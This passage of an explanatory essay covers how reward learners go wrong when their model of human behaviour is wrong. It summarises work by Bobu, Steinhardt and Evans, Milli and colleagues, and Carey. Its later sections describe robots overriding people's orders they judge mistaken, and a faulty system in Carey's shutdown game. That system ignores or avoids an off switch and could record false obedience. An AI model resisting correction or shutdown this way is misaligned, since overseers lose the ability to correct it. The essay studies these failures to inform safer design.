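The learner can detect the error if the shop also offers the two bags side by side, since no pair of values then fits all of Ada's choices. When all three kinds of choice are equally common, the best-fitting values of 3.27 and 6.55 imply that she refuses the large bag 1.4 times in 1,000 offers, but she refuses it about 10 times. A standard test of fit would almost certainly detect this mismatch after 3,000 choices in total, but it wouldn't reveal the cause. Ada may have lapses, her β may vary, or a large bag may be worth more to her when she sees it next to a small one.

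A flexible reward function hides errors in the human model. If the reward can depend freely on the state, the action and the next state, a Boltzmann learner can find a reward that matches any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Its model will then fit the person's behavior in any single environment, whatever their biases. Restricting the reward makes some errors detectable, but a false restriction can also cause a misfit.

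Freedman and colleagues point out that a mistake about someone's options is easy to detect when she picks an option missing from the learner's model. They recommend that the learner then fall back on a safe default. Their five classes of mistake cover the cases where she never picks such an option. They also measured whether each mistake made the learner more or less confident than it would have been with the correct options. Classes A1 and A3, which did little harm on average, tended to make it overconfident, while A2 and B2 tended to make it underconfident. B3, which caused by far the most regret, showed no clear pattern. A developer therefore couldn't have used the learner's confidence to identify the dangerous cases.

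### Reading a low β as a warning

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β to detect misfit. The robot estimates β together with the reward, which is a weighted sum of features. The weight vector has a fixed length of 1, so a high β means that some reward explains the person's behavior well. If β is low for every reward, the robot concludes that it can't represent what she wants, and it can ask her for clarification or ignore her input.

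In one study, researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered three features: how efficiently the arm moved, how far the cup was from the table, and how far it was from a laptop.

| What people tried to do | Does the robot have this feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right reward, with a high β for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
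| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear reward, and a very low β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a confident belief that they were avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear reward from one demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

The first two results are what Bobu and colleagues hoped for. In the third, some of the routes that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so a false reward explained them well. In the fourth, people lowered the cup gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. The robot had the right feature, but people's behaviour looked noisy because they understood staying close to the table differently.

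They also tested the idea on people who pushed the robot's arm to correct it while it was moving. The robot compared the effort of each push with the smallest effort that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If someone is trying to turn a tilted cup upright, and the robot knows only about height, most of the effort looks unnecessary. The robot then infers a low β and learns little from the push.

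In a study with 12 people, this robot ended up closer to the intended movement than one with a fixed β when people were correcting a feature it didn't know about (p = 0.001). The two did about equally well when it did know the feature. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with this robot, but didn't rate it significantly better at understanding or completing the task. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain doesn't learn from it what the person wanted.

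The method would miss Ada's lapses. With the reward for the large bag fixed at 1, the learner would estimate a β of 4.56, which suggests a fairly careful person. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can mistake a wrong model for slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as robots consider more kinds of reward, and say the remedy is much more input from the person, of more varied kinds.

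### Which predictions are worth checking?

Twenty choices of a new kind can cast serious doubt on a wrong model even when 10,000 choices of the old kind have not. If the learner has seen the two bags only on separate days, it values them at 3.56 and 4.56 and predicts that Ada would pick the large one over the small one 73% of the time. She would actually do so 97% of the time. In 20 such choices, she would usually pick the large bag at least 19 times, which has a probability of less than 2% under the learner's model.

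A new environment can also reveal that the human model is wrong. The learner that explained Ada's habitual walks with a reward of 2 for entering the park fits her behaviour perfectly on her usual streets. When roadworks make the road take two steps, the learner predicts that she will go through the park on 88% of days, but because of her habit she still does so on only 73%.

However, not every new environment exposes a wrong human model. In the earlier example of the two towns, a slightly wrong discount rate led the learner to infer a reward of 1.92 for entering the park instead of 0. If a developer tested this learner in a third town, where the path through the park is one step longer again, its prediction would be wrong by only 0.07 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 1.5 million walks. A better test is to offer Ada a walk in the park when the shop is closed. The learner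 predicts that she will go 87% of the time, but she would actually go 50% of the time, so a few dozen days would be enough to detect the error. But to choose this test, the developer would have to suspect that the reward for entering the park was wrong.

#### The warning from 2017

Steinhardt and Evans warned in 2017 that a model can predict people well and still be wrong about their values. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her goal could be right every time, but small errors in its details might push its accuracy below 99%.

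The usual measure of fit can favour the wrong model in the same way. Suppose the enjoyment model gives the boring task a 99% probability every day. Its total log loss is 99 × 0.01 for the ordinary days plus 4.6 for the last day, or 5.6. If the goal model gives each day's action a 94% probability, its total is 6.2, which is worse. Maximum likelihood would then choose the model in which she loves boring tasks, and the learner might keep her doing them even when a shortcut to her goal appeared.

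Their second example simulates a woman who has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last. One learner assumes that she plans perfectly apart from random noise, and estimates the amount of noise. After six days, it is very confident that she cares less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When she finally writes it, the learner attributes most of her behaviour to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. Bobu and colleagues look for this kind of rise in estimated noise, but here it comes only after days of confident error. A second learner, which allows that she may discount steeply over short delays, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

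People who expect better human models to solve the problem can cite that second learner. They can also argue that a model with the right goal should predict finer details, such as how someone studies and not just whether she does. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable but doubt that it always holds. They compare it with the history of language modelling, where linguists' theories implied that models based on the tree structure of sentences should do best, but simpler models that ignored this structure predicted the next word better.

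The comparison shows that a truer theory doesn't always predict better on average. A truer theory might still do better on the predictions that matter most for inferring values, which Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on. The case for better models is strong for biases researchers already know about, such as procrastination, but weaker for biases nobody has thought to include.

Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his choices in a wide range of situations, including many that never arise, so a learner can't correct the theory by improving its predictions. Steinhardt and Evans say that people reject this theory because of what they know about addiction. They mention a proposal to give more weight to choices people make after careful reflection, but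 note that turning it into a practical and safe algorithm is still difficult.

### When should a learner disobey?

If a learner can't detect its own mistakes, the person it serves may still be able to correct it, provided it listens. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot infers the person's reward from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest expected reward. They prove that if its model is correct, the robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better unless the person never makes mistakes.

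Suppose Ada orders cherries, plums or turnips each day, worth 3, 2 and 0 to her, and her orders follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1. A robot that always obeys her gives her an average value of 2.64 a day. A robot that has learned her tastes brings cherries whatever she orders, which gives her 3. But if habit makes 55% of her orders plums and only 40% cherries, the obedient robot gives her 2.3. The learner, which still assumes the Boltzmann model, mistakes plums for her favourite and gives her only 2, because it brings plums every day, even when she orders cherries.

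Milli and colleagues simulated a robot with the wrong list of features. When features were missing, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the list included irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it would have with the right list, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. They therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model. This advice conflicts somewhat with the need to detect errors, since a more complex model can mistake a person's habit for something they want. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated people followed the Boltzmann formula exactly.

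They also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and tests each one separately to see whether any reward it can represent would make that order the best choice. If Ada picks melons by ripeness and the robot knows only about size, it can explain an order for the largest or smallest melon but not for one in between. If too many orders fail, the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

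#### More data can make a learner harder to correct

A learner interprets corrections with the same human model that caused its mistake. Earlier, the learner that ignored Ada's lapses bought her a small bag when she would have preferred a ticket with a 60% chance of a large one. Suppose it has seen 10,000 offers of each bag, and she now tells it to get the ticket. Under its model, she would give this order by mistake 31% of the time, so it treats the order as probably a mistake. She would have to ask for the ticket about 200 times in a row before its maximum-likelihood values favoured the ticket. If it had seen only 100 offers of each bag, two requests would be enough.

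Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes a similar argument about shutdown. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and an AI system share a reward that only the person knows. Earlier theorems showed that such a system has a reason to accept shutdown, because the instruction is evidence about the reward. Carey points out that these theorems require the system's beliefs about the reward to be correct, given what it has observed.

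Carey illustrates this with a small game. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the system value the −50 outcome at +54. A system with this error takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it expects to gain at least 2. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of all games, which lowers the average payoff to −1.05 even if the best action is taken in every other game.

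An off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the faulty system values continuing more than stopping. If programmers force the system to obey the switch, the person can achieve a positive average reward, but a faulty system may avoid situations in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down makes the system shut down even when nothing is wrong. Carey also tries a reward equal to what the system would have received by continuing. The result depends on whether avoiding the switch brings the system a slight gain or a slight loss.

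Carey chose the 10% and the −50 to illustrate the point, so the game can't be used to estimate how likely such failures are. A sign error is also cruder than a slightly wrong human model, although Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause similar problems.

Carey also describes an error that the check by Milli and colleagues would miss. Suppose the robot can't distinguish sweet cherries from sour ones and records both as "cherries". Ada orders sweet cherries every day, and the robot predicts each order correctly. Once it has passed the check, it brings her sour ones. If it instead confused shutting down with carrying on, it could ignore every instruction to stop and still record that it had obeyed.

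Carey prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system would need a slight incentive to keep the module and none to disable it. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL but doesn't construct one. The module would let Ada switch off a robot that keeps bringing her plums, but it wouldn't teach the robot that she prefers cherries.
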